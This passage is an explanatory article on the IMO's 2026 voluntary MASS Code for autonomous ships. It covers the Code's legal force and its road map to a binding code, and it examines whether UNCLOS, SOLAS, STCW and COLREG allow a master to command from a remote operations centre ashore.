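# Human oversight and remote operation of autonomous ships under IMO rules

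## What is an autonomous ship, and what force do IMO's rules for it have?

An autonomous ship is a vessel on which software or people ashore do some of the work that a crew on board would otherwise do, such as keeping a lookout, steering or tending the engines. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first worldwide safety rules for such ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The Code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July 2026. When it announced the Code, IMO (2026) said that the number of crewless or remotely operated ships was limited, but that a growing number were going through successful trials.

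IMO makes rules for shipping but neither registers ships nor inspects them. Its founding convention dates from 1948, and an Assembly of member states and an elected Council govern it, according to PortNews' *IMO chief tells delegates to deliver global greenhouse gas measure* (2026). It has 176 member states, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Its Maritime Safety Committee handles safety and security, and adopted the MASS Code. The committee also updates the main safety treaty and amends the rules on seafarers' training, according to IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC)*.

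The flag State, the State where a ship is registered, is the first to be responsible for applying the rules. IMO texts call its government the Administration when it acts as the ship's regulator. The Administration surveys the ship and issues its certificates, or authorises a classification society (a body that sets technical standards for ships) to do so. On board, one person, the master (commonly called the captain), commands the ship and is responsible for its safe operation.

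An autonomous ship also has to fit within older treaties, and four of them matter most:

- UNCLOS, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, sets out the rights and duties of States at sea, including a flag State's duties towards its own ships.
- SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, governs the construction, equipment and safe operation of merchant ships.
- STCW, the convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers, governs the qualifications of crews and the way they keep watch.
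- COLREG, the collision regulations, governs how ships keep clear of one another.

SOLAS, STCW and COLREG are IMO treaties. According to IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, autonomous ships will have to operate within UNCLOS, although it is not an IMO treaty. In the Code's preamble, IMO acknowledges that it developed its existing instruments on the assumption that a ship has at least a minimum crew on board. Technical standards rest on the same assumption. In 2017 the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) reviewed its own resolutions and found 191 that required a human presence on the ship, according to its *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)* (2026).

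### What makes a ship a MASS

In the Code, IMO defines a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, as "a ship which, to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". The Code also covers ships that a person ashore steers by remote control, though these depend on human interaction at every moment. The chapter on application is therefore a better guide to what IMO meant than the definition alone. It applies the Code to ships with systems and functions that enable "autonomous or remote operations", and provides that "MASS", wherever the word appears, means a ship to which the Code applies.

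The Code uses "autonomous" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, applying it to processes or equipment but never to a whole ship. Equipment is autonomous if it has been designed and verified to "determine control action(s) without human intervention" under specified conditions. A control action can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision, or carrying the decision out, so a system can be autonomous in only part of a task. For example, software may detect another vessel and work out its course autonomously but leave the decision to turn to an officer.

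Remote operation means running a ship's functions and systems from outside the ship. A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of those functions. The definition does not require the centre to be on land. A remote operator is a qualified person employed or engaged to operate some or all of the ship's functions from an ROC.

Merchant ships have used automation, such as autopilots that hold a heading, for decades without becoming autonomous ships. The Code's preamble states that more automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS. A MASS differs from other ships in using autonomous or remotely operated technology to augment or replace functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform in running the ship. "Augments" is harder to apply than "replaces", because an autopilot surely augments the work of the person at the helm, and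 the Code does not list which systems qualify. In practice the flag State decides such cases, since the Code applies only where that State's Administration finds the existing rules unworkable or inadequate. SOLAS already has rules for autopilots, so the Administration has no reason to apply the Code to a ship with an autopilot and an officer on the bridge.

The Code's provisions also apply to individual functions, even when people on board handle everything else. A cargo ship with a full crew and an autonomous navigation system can be a MASS. A MASS may have nobody on board, but the Code's definition does not require this.

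### From four degrees to modes of operation

IMO used a scale of four degrees of autonomy for an earlier review of its treaties. On a degree one ship, seafarers are on board and in control, with help from automated processes and decision support. Some operations may run unsupervised at times, but the crew is ready to take over. A degree two ship is controlled from another location, with seafarers available on board. A degree three ship is also controlled from another location but has no seafarers on board. On a degree four ship, the operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

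The scale uses a single label to describe two separate matters, who or what controls the ship and whether anyone is on board. It has no obvious place for a ship that navigates autonomously while engineers on board look after the machinery. It also does not fit a ship controlled by its crew when leaving port, by software on the open sea and by remote operators on arrival.

The Code's definitions use "modes of operation" rather than such a scale. A mode describes whether the ship's functions run autonomously or remotely and whether people are on board, and it can change during a voyage. The owner sets out the modes in the Concept of Operations, the document that describes the ship and the part people play in running it. In the model that IMO annexed to the Code, this document covers which functions are assigned to people and which to software, who or what supervises each function, whether on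 board or remotely, and under what conditions the ship switches modes. According to IACS, the Committee agreed on "modes of operation" as a working term in June 2023.

As Shipping Australia (2026) correctly reported in June, the Code deals with how functions are designed, operated and limited, instead of placing the whole ship on a scale of autonomy. It has no rules for "degree three" ships, for example. Some of the press missed this change. In the week of adoption, Schuler (2026) wrote in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* that the framework defines four levels of autonomy. Eleven days later, Morgan (2026) set out all four degrees in *IMO Adopts MASS Code* and wrote that the Code addresses each of them. The confusion is understandable, because the kinds of ship that the degrees describe do mostly fall within the Code's scope.

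### The road to adoption

IMO first reviewed its existing treaties in a regulatory scoping exercise, which Haynes Boone's *Slow steaming to a mandatory international MASS code* dates from 2017 to 2021. The Maritime Safety Committee finished its share in May 2021, though Schuler's report gives that year as the start of the exercise. The Legal Committee finished in July 2021, and the Facilitation Committee, which deals with port formalities, approved its results in May 2022. Reviewers sorted treaty provisions into four groups: those that applied to autonomous ships and prevented their operation, those that applied and needed no action, those that applied but might need amendment or clarification, and those that did not apply.

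The Legal Committee concluded that the liability and compensation treaties it oversees could generally accommodate autonomous ships without major adjustments, and the Facilitation Committee reached much the same view of its own convention. The safety treaties were harder to apply to autonomous ships because many provisions assume manual operations, alarms on the bridge, or people at hand to fight fires and secure cargo. Both the safety and the legal reviewers listed the roles of the master and the remote operator among the questions IMO had to resolve first.

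IMO's *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials* (2019) addressed shipbuilders' and owners' wish to test their systems at sea. The guidelines define a trial as an experiment or series of experiments "conducted over a limited period". A trial should provide at least the same degree of safety, security and environmental protection as the existing instruments. The flag State authorises the ship to take part, and where necessary the organisers should also obtain authorisation from the coastal State or port State where the trial takes place. Because the guidelines cover only trials, a company that wanted to put such a ship into regular service needed more permanent rules.

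The three committees agreed between October 2021 and May 2022 to write a code, first as a voluntary version and then as a binding one. IACS, which took part in the drafting, has kept a session-by-session record that shows the target dates getting steadily later.

| Targets as of | Voluntary Code | Binding Code |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to May 2022 | Complete in 2025 | Complete in 2028 |
| May 2024 | Adopt at the Committee's 110th session (June 2025) | In force in 2032 |
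| December 2024 | Adopt in May 2026 | Adopt by 1 July 2030, in force on 1 January 2032 |

The Committee met the last of these targets for the voluntary text. It finalised a large part of the Code in June 2025, and a working group met from 29 September to 3 October 2025 to work on what IMO calls the human element, including the chapter on manning, training and watchkeeping. The Committee adopted the Code by resolution MSC.595(111) at its 111th session, from 13 to 22 May 2026.

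Delegations generally supported finishing the work at that session, but some had reservations, which IMO recorded in the Committee's report. One State insisted that the outcome be consistent with UNCLOS, especially on the responsibilities of the flag State and the master, and restated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into waters under its jurisdiction. Another view was that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee such ships. The Cook Islands objected that the draft took too little account of the human element, and asked how IMO would secure a just transition to other work for the many seafarers, particularly those from developing countries, who could lose their jobs.

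### What force the Code has

The MASS Code is not binding, and it becomes law for a shipowner only if a government makes it so, for instance by writing it into national rules or by making compliance a condition of approval. Binding IMO texts use "shall", but the Code uses "should" throughout, as in "Every MASS should have on board a valid MASS Safety Certificate". In the resolution that carries the Code, the Committee invites governments to give effect to it from 1 July 2026 and urges them to facilitate the safe operation of autonomous ships that comply. The Code can easily be mistaken for law because it often refers to "requirements", and because IMO headed its announcement with the statement that the new framework "will regulate" these ships.

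One of the Code's stated principles is that it should be non-mandatory but written to ease a later transition to mandatory status. Parts I and II contain mostly prescriptive provisions on matters such as certificates, approval, risk assessment and manning. Part III is goal-based. For each area of operation, from navigation to mooring, it sets a goal and the functions a system must perform, and leaves the technical solution to the designer. The standard throughout the Code is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

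The Code applies only to cargo ships within SOLAS chapter I and any ROC associated with them. Broadly, that means cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) on international voyages. The Code excludes passenger ships, and according to Morgan, IMO put off the question of including them until it has more experience. It also excludes high-speed cargo craft under SOLAS chapter X, warships, naval auxiliaries, and other government ships on non-commercial service. In the resolution, the Committee invites governments to apply the Code to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable. That invitation may matter more than it appears to, because many short voyages between specific ports never leave one country's waters, and IMO wrote before adoption that most predictions confine autonomous or semi-autonomous operation to short voyages of this kind.

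A cargo ship of the right size with the right equipment comes under the Code only if the Administration also deems compliance with other applicable instruments "impracticable or insufficient". A rule might be impracticable because it requires a manual task on an unattended bridge, or insufficient because it does not address the loss of a data link to shore. The flag State makes this judgement, so two flag States could reach different conclusions about identical ships. Since "MASS" in the Code means a ship to which the Code applies, they would also disagree about whether those ships are MASS.

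Where the Code applies, it supplements the treaties and does not replace them. SOLAS still binds the ship, and IMO states in the preamble that both the Code and the use of autonomous ships must conform to international law, including UNCLOS. A voluntary resolution of one committee could not change a treaty. The Code can help a flag State use the flexibility already in SOLAS, which lets an Administration grant exemptions in some circumstances and accept equivalent arrangements in others. The Code's approval process follows IMO's existing guidelines on alternatives and equivalents. The MASS Safety Certificate is additional to the ordinary SOLAS certificates. If a ship meets a SOLAS requirement through the Code, the resulting exemption or equivalent should appear on the SOLAS certificate, and a record attached to the MASS certificate should list each authorised deviation beside the alternative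 solution.

The paperwork therefore shows an inspector where the ship departs from the usual rules and on whose authority. It does not compel another State to agree with the flag State's judgement, and the resolution allows governments to require additional safety measures within their own jurisdictions. The Code also records IMO's understanding that a MASS has no privilege over conventional ships.

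### The road map to a binding Code

The Committee plans to replace the voluntary Code with a binding one. Under the road map it endorsed in May 2026, work on the binding text begins in 2028. The binding Code and a new chapter XVI of SOLAS are due to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032. SOLAS binds the States that are party to it, so a chapter that requires compliance with the Code would turn the Code's provisions into treaty obligations. IMO used the same method for its code on ships in polar waters, which SOLAS chapter XIV made mandatory.

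During the experience-building phase between the two versions, States are to gather evidence from use of the voluntary Code. The road map divides the phase into three workstreams: collecting data, analysing them, and drafting the binding Code and the SOLAS chapter. The road map also provides for four summary reports on the data and one comprehensive report. Other IMO bodies, with expertise ranging from training to ship design, are to review the Code at the same time.

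IMO has not yet decided how the evidence-gathering will work. Several governments and organisations sent proposals to the May session. South Korea suggested a three-stage scheme modelled on the one used for IMO's ballast water convention. Japan wanted a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea asked for standardised data collection and strict timelines. The Committee agreed to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time before discussing a framework, as IMO reported afterwards. Work on the framework moved to the next session, along with the design of a reporting template and a data repository. That session meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). In early December, five months after the Code took effect, States could apply it to ships but had no agreed form for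 reporting what they learned.

Several delegations told the working group that the dates of 2030 for adoption and 2032 for entry into force appeared unrealistic, and suggested delaying entry into force until 2036. IMO normally brings SOLAS amendments into force in four-year cycles, so a text that misses 2032 would usually wait until 2036. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, on the understanding that the Committee may have to revisit that target.

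On the evidence so far, the delegations that asked for more time have a stronger argument than the one for haste. The binding Code has already slipped from 2028 to 2032. The phase that should supply its evidence has no method yet, and so few crewless or remotely operated ships are in service that the first reports will have little to draw on. One view expressed at the May session was that the 2030 date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. The argument for haste is that IACS regards the absence of clear requirements as the main obstacle to the development of autonomous ships, and a voluntary code that each flag State applies as it sees fit only partly removes that obstacle. The Committee could still take longer, because the road map provides for an assessment of whether the binding text is mature enough and a possible revision of the date it enters into force.

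## Did the older treaties require a master on board?

UNCLOS, SOLAS, STCW and COLREG were adopted between 1972 and 1982, and the MASS Code leaves all four in force. None of their main provisions on the master explicitly requires the master to be on board. But STCW specifies where watchkeeping officers must be, and many other provisions assume there is a crew on board.

Lawyers disagree about how to read the treaties. On a functional reading, command, manning and look-out are tasks that people may perform from anywhere if they have the means. On a presence reading, the treaties presuppose people on board, so governments must amend them before a ship can sail without anyone on it. The four treaties are worded differently, and neither reading fits all of them equally well.

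### UNCLOS: "in the charge of a master and officers"

Article 94(4)(b) of UNCLOS requires the flag State to ensure that each ship is "in the charge of a master and officers" with appropriate qualifications, particularly in seamanship, navigation, communications and marine engineering. The crew must also be "appropriate in qualification and numbers" for the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment. The article appears in full in IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024), to which the secretariat annexed a collection of treaty provisions on the master.

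In ordinary English, a person can be in charge of something without being inside it. The neighbouring paragraph 4(a) strengthens the functional reading, because it requires the ship to have charts, nautical publications and navigational instruments "on board", a phrase the drafters did not use for the master. This is only modest evidence, though. A ship could easily leave port without the right charts, whereas in 1982 hardly anyone would have thought it necessary to forbid a master from staying ashore.

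Other articles better fit the reading that the master must be on board. Article 98 limits the master's duty to assist people in distress where there is serious danger to "the ship, the crew or the passengers". Article 27 provides for contact between a consular officer and the ship's crew when a coastal State makes an arrest on board. These provisions show that the drafters pictured a crew on board, but they only protect a crew and do not require the ship to carry one.

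Article 94 seems to exclude a ship for which no human being is responsible. Because the size of the crew depends on the ship's equipment, a State can argue that a highly automated ship needs no crew. It cannot argue the same about the master and officers, because the article requires every ship to have them. Beckman (2022), a law of the sea specialist at the National University of Singapore, similarly argued at an IMO seminar that IMO can oblige flag States to ensure that autonomous ships are continuously under the control of persons "serving as" master and crew, and to stay in constant communication with the ships. His wording defines the roles by what people do. He also advised IMO to consult the United Nations' law of the sea division on how to interpret UNCLOS, which suggests that he did not think IMO should settle the point alone.

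A prior question under national law is whether a vessel with nobody on board is a "ship" at all. UNCLOS has no general definition of a ship. Article 29 requires a warship to be "manned by a crew", but UNCLOS sets no such condition for merchant ships. The Comité Maritime International, a federation of national maritime law associations, asked its members about this. The Maritime Law Association of Australia and New Zealand replied, in *Unmanned Ships*, that it was uncertain whether a cargo ship with no master or crew on board would be a "vessel" under Australia's merchant shipping law. A national parliament can remove that doubt by legislation, without amending the treaty.

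### SOLAS: manning and the master's discretion

Regulation 14 of SOLAS chapter V requires governments to ensure that, from the point of view of safety of life at sea, their ships are "sufficiently and efficiently manned". For ships covered by SOLAS chapter I, governments must also set a minimum safe manning level and issue a document recording it. The regulation does not specify a crew size. IMO's guidance, resolution A.1047(27), lists the level of automation as a factor to consider, so governments have long accepted that better equipment can justify a smaller crew.

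That reasoning is harder to extend to a ship with no one on board. To man a ship ordinarily means to put people on it, and few people would call an empty ship sufficiently manned. The functional answer is that the regulation exists to protect life, that an empty ship exposes no crew to danger, and that operators ashore can do the work that keeps other vessels safe. This argument is fair for a ship under continuous human control from shore, but strained for one that nobody is watching.

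Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, reads the Code's reference to the manning resolution as requiring a minimum number of personnel on board, and asks whether a ship could then operate completely autonomously in practice. Her analysis relies on the draft that went to the May 2026 session. The reference does not settle the question, because the resolution is voluntary and guides an Administration's judgement about how many people a ship needs.

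SOLAS does use the words "on board" when presence matters to a particular task. Regulation 10 of chapter III, on lifeboats and liferafts, requires enough trained persons on board to muster and assist the others, and enough crew to operate the survival craft needed for "the total number of persons on board". If that total is zero, there is nobody to evacuate and the requirement has no practical effect. The manning regulation's paragraphs on language are harder to reconcile with an unmanned ship. They require each seafarer to understand orders in the ship's working language, and generally require English on the bridge for safety communications with other ships and with the shore, which implies that someone is on the bridge to speak.

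Regulation 34-1 of chapter V protects the master's discretion. The owner, the charterer, the operating company and anyone else must not "prevent or restrict the master of the ship from taking or executing any decision" that the master's professional judgement finds necessary for safety of life or protection of the marine environment. The rule does not depend on where the master is, but moving the master ashore would change how the protection works. A master in a remote operations centre may work near a manager who wants the ship to keep to schedule, while a master at sea is out of the company's immediate reach. A remote master also needs a working data link to execute a decision.

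Several lesser provisions imply that the master is on the ship. Under chapter IX, the ship must carry a copy of the company's safety management document so that "the master can produce it on request". Under chapter VII, the master "or other person having charge of the ship" must report the loss of dangerous goods overboard. The company takes over that duty if the ship is abandoned, so the drafters evidently expected the master to leave with the crew. SOLAS already allows some help from shore, however. A large passenger ship may carry a stability computer or rely on shore-based support to show the master how the ship will behave after flooding. The master decides in either case, although the rule was plainly written for a master on the damaged ship.

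A delegation to the joint working group, unnamed in IMO's report, made the strongest claim about SOLAS. It cited the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which chapter IX makes binding on shipping companies and which gives the master "overriding authority" over safety and pollution prevention. The delegation said this principle was independent of technology and, as drafted, implied that the master had to be on board. The wording gives the argument some support because, under the Code, the master reports deficiencies to "shore-based management" and requests assistance from the company, which suggests that the master is at sea and the company is on land. But the passage is about who reports to whom, and a master in an operations centre could report to the same managers and still overrule them.

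### STCW: officers "physically present"

STCW is the hardest of the four treaties to reconcile with remote command. Regulation VIII/2 requires the master of every ship to make adequate watchkeeping arrangements. While on duty, officers in charge of the navigational watch must be "physically present on the navigating bridge or in a directly associated location" at all times, and the regulation gives the chartroom and the bridge control room as examples. Under the mandatory part of the STCW Code, the officer may "in no circumstances leave the bridge until properly relieved".

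These provisions concern watch officers. They do not require the master to be on the bridge, nor do they explicitly require the master to be on board. STCW defines the master as the person having command of a ship, with no reference to location. But a master ashore would have to arrange for officers to be physically present on board, so a ship with nobody on board could not comply.

Supporters of remote operation have two ways around the wording. One is to treat the remote operations centre as a "directly associated location", which the MASS Code lets an Administration designate it as. Before the Code was adopted, one delegation told the Committee that this provision should not change mandatory requirements such as bridge watchkeeping, though it accepted that interpretations might vary. According to IMO's record, it also thought governments had too little experience with such centres to decide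 the matter. The delegation's treaty argument was the stronger one, because a chartroom and a bridge control room are compartments close to the bridge, from which an officer can reach the windows in a few steps. "Physically present" would mean very little if an officer could meet the requirement through a data connection from another country.

The other argument is that STCW does not apply to a ship with nobody on board, because article III applies the convention to "seafarers serving on board" seagoing ships. Regulation VIII/2 would then be no obstacle. This fits the text of article III and is probably the best argument for a ship with no crew. However, it would leave the operators ashore outside the main international standard for seafarers' training and watchkeeping. UNCLOS would still require the flag State to ensure that the people in charge were qualified, but STCW would no longer set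 the standard for their qualifications. The argument also does not help a ship that has engineers on board while someone ashore navigates. STCW would still apply to that ship's seafarers, so regulation VIII/2 would remain an obstacle to leaving the bridge empty.

Engine rooms are a precedent for unattended operation. Under STCW regulation VIII/2, the engineer in charge of a watch may be "immediately available and on call" and must be physically present in the machinery space only when required. SOLAS has separate rules, which cover alarms and automatic controls, for machinery spaces that are unattended for part of the day. Governments were therefore willing to let technology replace continuous attendance, but they wrote specific rules to allow it. They have not written comparable rules in STCW for an unattended bridge.

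### COLREG: good seamanship and look-out

Rule 5 of COLREG requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". The look-out must allow a "full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision". The rule places the duty on the vessel and does not specify where the person looking and listening must be. An operator who watches camera images and hears sound signals through microphones is using sight and hearing, so the functional reading works reasonably well for remote control. Whether the look-out is "proper" depends on the equipment, for example whether it lets the operator make out a small unlit boat at night or tell the direction of a fog signal.

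It is more doubtful whether a look-out kept entirely by software would comply. The phrase "as well as" makes radar and other aids an addition to sight and hearing, so a ship that relied on radar alone would not comply. The ordinary meaning of "sight and hearing" in a rule from 1972 is human perception, although one could argue that a camera linked to image-recognition software sees. The rule's purpose favours allowing software, since a system that detected more hazards than a tired officer would do more to prevent collisions. If governments want to allow it, amending the rule would be safer than leaving courts to decide whether a camera meets the requirement of sight.

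Under rule 2(a), the vessel, its owner, its master and its crew remain answerable for neglecting the rules or any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". Lawyers often call this the duty of good seamanship. It sets a standard of conduct without specifying where anyone must be. The duty changes with practice, but there is hardly any ordinary practice yet for remotely commanded ships. After a collision, a court would probably compare the remote operator with a competent officer on the bridge. Rule 2(b) calls for more judgement than rule 2(a), because it requires due regard to special circumstances that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. An experienced person ashore can exercise that judgement if given enough information. Software could follow the steering rules perfectly and still fail to detect when it needs to depart from them.

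### Reading old words for new ships

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the rules for settling disputes over what a treaty means. Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Courts treat this rule as customary law, so it also governs treaties older than the Convention's entry into force in 1980. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. Article 32 allows the use of drafting history as a supplementary aid.

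A treaty term can come to cover more over time. In 2009 the International Court of Justice interpreted the word "commerce" in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua on navigation of the San Juan River. The Court held that when parties use a generic term in a treaty of continuing duration, they should be presumed to have meant it to evolve, and it found that commerce now included carrying tourists. "Master", "crew" and "look-out" are generic terms in treaties with no end date, so the case supports the functional reading. It gives much less support to a functional reading of the STCW rule, because "physically present" sets a condition rather than naming a category whose contents can change. Reading the phrase to include people in another country would remove that condition.

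Much of the scholarship on the other side describes assumptions in the treaties. Carey (2017) observes that maritime law adapted to steam and containers but evolved over centuries on the assumption that a crew was on board. She asks where the law demands a human presence, and whether a ship with nobody on board can provide functional equivalents of a crew, a master and a pilot. Her question usefully separates what lawmakers assumed from what they required. The assumption that a crew was on board can explain why a rule has gaps, but it doesn't make the rule a prohibition on ships without one.

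In *Unmanned Vessels and the UNCLOS*, Petrig argues that the absence of persons on board is enough to "unhinge" a series of concepts in the UNCLOS provisions on suppressing maritime crime, including its rules on jurisdiction. For example, the definition of piracy in article 101 refers to acts by "the crew or the passengers of a private ship", and someone who seizes control of a vessel from a computer ashore does not obviously fit that description. Petrig's argument is persuasive for provisions like this one, where the people on the ship are part of the definition, but it does not apply to article 94, which is about responsibility for a ship.

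The article *Law enforcement in autonomous shipping* identifies a "presumption of physicality" in how UNCLOS divides enforcement powers between flag States and coastal States. It proposes moving towards a rule based on the remote operations centre, or negotiating new agreements. Both are proposals for new law on enforcement, where the present rules work badly. A State could accept them and still hold that article 94 permits a master ashore.

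Friedman raises a related problem with pollution. In her account, UNCLOS regards pollution as an act by humans, so she suggests that a spill caused by technology without human intervention might not count. That seems too literal, because the definition covers substances that people introduce into the sea "directly or indirectly", and people who send out an automated tanker have surely introduced its oil at least indirectly. Still, her example shows how far a presence reading could go if an interpreter applied it to every mention of a human being.

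Mariners object on more practical grounds. In *MASS*, an article for the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, ship's captain Elsayed treats the location of the master and crew as a critical safety concern and argues for adequate crewing as a precaution. Safety matters to the legal question because the Vienna rules take account of a treaty's object and purpose. A treaty on the safety of life at sea should not be read to allow command from shore if that proves less safe, but its purpose favours the functional reading if command from shore proves as safe. Evidence from experiments and operations can therefore affect the legal answer where the text leaves room, as it does in UNCLOS, in most of SOLAS and in COLREG.

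### What IMO's own reviewers concluded

IMO's scoping review did not choose between the readings. Its safety reviewers identified the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" as a gap common to several treaties. The difficulty was greatest for ships controlled from shore with nobody on board, and for ships whose operating systems made the decisions. On such a ship, an existing duty of the master might fall to a remote operator, a manager or nobody. The reviewers also asked whether a remote operator should count as a seafarer, which partly determines whether STCW applies.

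Because these words recur in treaties under different committees, separate answers could have produced one master for safety purposes and another for salvage or port formalities. The Maritime Safety, Legal and Facilitation Committees therefore referred the common issues to a joint working group. At its second session, in April 2023, the group agreed on three points that IMO restated in the report of the third:

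- Every MASS should have a human master who is responsible for it, however autonomous the ship is and whichever mode it operates in.
- In some cases the master can be ashore, depending on the ship's technology and on whether anyone is on board.
- The master should have the means to intervene when necessary, again regardless of the mode of operation.

At its second session, the group also set out the possibility of one master being responsible for several ships, according to a 2025 draft submission to IMO prepared by the United Kingdom and held by the Council of the European Union. This would be a large departure from existing practice. Article 94 requires each ship to be in the charge of a master. It does not expressly require a different master for each ship, but its drafters had no reason to consider one master commanding several.

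The group met again from 8 to 10 May 2024 and agreed that a master may delegate certain tasks and functions but not the overriding responsibility and authority of command. On conventional ships, too, an officer keeps the watch while the master sleeps, but the master remains responsible. According to IMO, the Committee later considered whether the MASS Code needed separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks and decided that it did not at this stage.

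The delegations could not agree on what should happen when the master is ashore and other people are on the ship, and the group left the question to the Maritime Safety Committee. If the connection fails, the people on board are cut off from the person who commands them. One suggestion was that someone on board with a master's qualifications could take on the master's tasks until the link returned. Another view was that qualifications alone would not be enough to determine who could step in. There was also concern about an operations centre that changed masters with each watch, because someone in command for only a few hours may find it hard to fulfil the responsibility, although ferry companies commonly change masters in this way. The group concluded that it had no further work to do at that stage and recommended meeting again only if one of the three committees asked.

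The agreement that a master "may not need to be on board" carries political weight, since delegations from dozens of States and observers from shipowners', shipmasters' and seafarers' organisations attended the 2024 session at which the group recalled it. But it is not an authoritative interpretation of UNCLOS. The group was advising IMO's committees on future rules, and its members were not acting as parties to the convention. The United States and Türkiye, for example, attended in 2024 but are not parties. The group's conclusions show that many governments find the functional reading acceptable, but they are not an agreement between the parties of the kind article 31 describes.

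### What a voluntary code can change

The Code cannot release a State from a treaty obligation, but it can show how governments understand an open-ended phrase and give an Administration a method for deciding whether an unusual ship is safe enough. If many States apply the Code and nobody objects, their practice may eventually count as evidence of what the treaties mean. UNCLOS also requires flag States to conform to "generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices". Widely used provisions of the Code might one day qualify, but they are very unlikely to qualify yet because the Code is so new.

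Friedman notes that the Committee that negotiated the Code is a technical body, and that the Code does not address all the consequences of conforming to UNCLOS. This matters less for the master's location, because article 94 of UNCLOS does not rule out a master ashore, but the conflict with STCW remains.

Some provisions are easier to amend than others. Changes to the technical chapters of SOLAS, or to the regulations annexed to STCW, normally enter into force unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments could therefore change regulation VIII/2 without waiting for each parliament to act. The phrase "serving on board" is in an article of STCW, and amending an article requires express acceptance by two thirds of the parties. UNCLOS is harder still to amend, because a single objection defeats a proposal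 under its simplified procedure. States have preferred to supplement it with separate agreements, so UNCLOS will almost certainly accommodate remote masters only through interpretation, if at all.

The planned SOLAS chapter on autonomous ships would not by itself remove the words "physically present" from STCW. IMO says the Committee has agreed to eventually set mandatory standards for training, certification and watchkeeping "in an appropriate IMO instrument", which leaves open whether that instrument will be STCW.

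Until then, a flag State has to rely on the exemptions and equivalents that the treaties already allow. An exemption releases a ship from a requirement, while an equivalent lets the ship fulfil the requirement's purpose by other means. These clauses cover only some of the obstacles to remote command.

| Clause | What the flag State may do | Limits for remote command |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAS chapter I, regulation 4 | Exempt a ship with novel features, if the States it will visit accept its safety arrangements | Covers construction, fire safety, life-saving and radio, but not chapter V |
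| SOLAS chapter I, regulation 5 | Accept another fitting, appliance or provision that is at least as effective | Suits equipment better than people |
| SOLAS chapter V, regulation 3 | Grant partial or conditional exemptions and equivalents on navigation safety | The voyage must make full compliance unreasonable or unnecessary |
| STCW article IX | Accept other training arrangements, including shipboard organisation adapted to new technology | Does not clearly reach the rule on physical presence |
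| STCW regulation I/13 | Authorise trials of automated or integrated systems | Lasts for a limited period |
| COLREG rule 1(e) | Accept the closest possible compliance for vessels of special construction or purpose | Covers lights, shapes and sound signals, but not look-out |

Replacing bridge windows with cameras is a comparatively easy case because SOLAS specifies what a person must be able to see from the steering position, and an owner can compare a camera system with that standard point by point. The owner submits the design and a risk assessment, and the Administration approves the system if it provides at least the same level of safety. An Administration that accepts an equivalent under chapter I must send the details to IMO, which circulates them to other governments.

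No such measurable standard exists for a master's presence. The Administration would have to identify what the master contributes by being on board, such as inspecting damage in person and restoring order in an emergency, and then show that the people and equipment replacing the master perform as well. If the flag State considers that a treaty does not require the master to be on board, it needs no exemption and can set the manning level accordingly, but it bears the risk that a port State reads the treaty differently.

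The voyage-based exemption in SOLAS chapter V is the most useful for early projects. It depends on the distance from shore, the length and nature of the voyage and the general absence of navigational hazards. The Administration must also consider the effect on the safety of all other ships. A short, familiar coastal route is far more likely to qualify than an ocean crossing. STCW does not apply to ships that navigate only in inland waters, or in or close to sheltered waters or areas where port regulations apply. A State can therefore allow remote navigation in these waters without deciding whether an operations centre ashore is part of the bridge.

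## Where must the master be under the MASS Code, and for what does the master answer?

The older treaties give governments some discretion to accept a master ashore. Under the MASS Code, the master may work on board or at a remote operations centre (ROC), but should be physically present on the ship if there are "crew or persons on board". A human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any given time.

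The MASS Code requires the master to be human, so a computer cannot hold the role. Software can still perform or supervise control actions, because the Code allows an "agent" that does either to be a person or a program. One program could steer a ship while another checked the steering. The owner would still need a person who answers for the ship's safe operation "at all times", even if that person did not need to act for days.

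The on-board rule does not require anyone to steer from the bridge. Onboard crew and remote operators may share the watch, so a ship could sail with a master and two engineers on board while officers at a ROC handled the navigation. But the owner could not send the two engineers without a master. The master can therefore move ashore only after the last engineer has left too, unless an engineer on board also holds a master's certificate, which is uncommon.

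### How IMO arrived at the rule

The rule is stricter than the principle IMO's joint working group agreed in 2023, which based the master's location on both the ship's technology and whether anyone was on board. The group debated the issue in May 2024 without resolving it. One delegation wanted clear conditions for handing responsibility to a master ashore, because it saw a risk of undermining the existing regulatory regime. IMO also recorded the view that a master could keep commanding a crewed ship from a ROC, delegating tasks as necessary, if there were backup plans and a sufficient connection.

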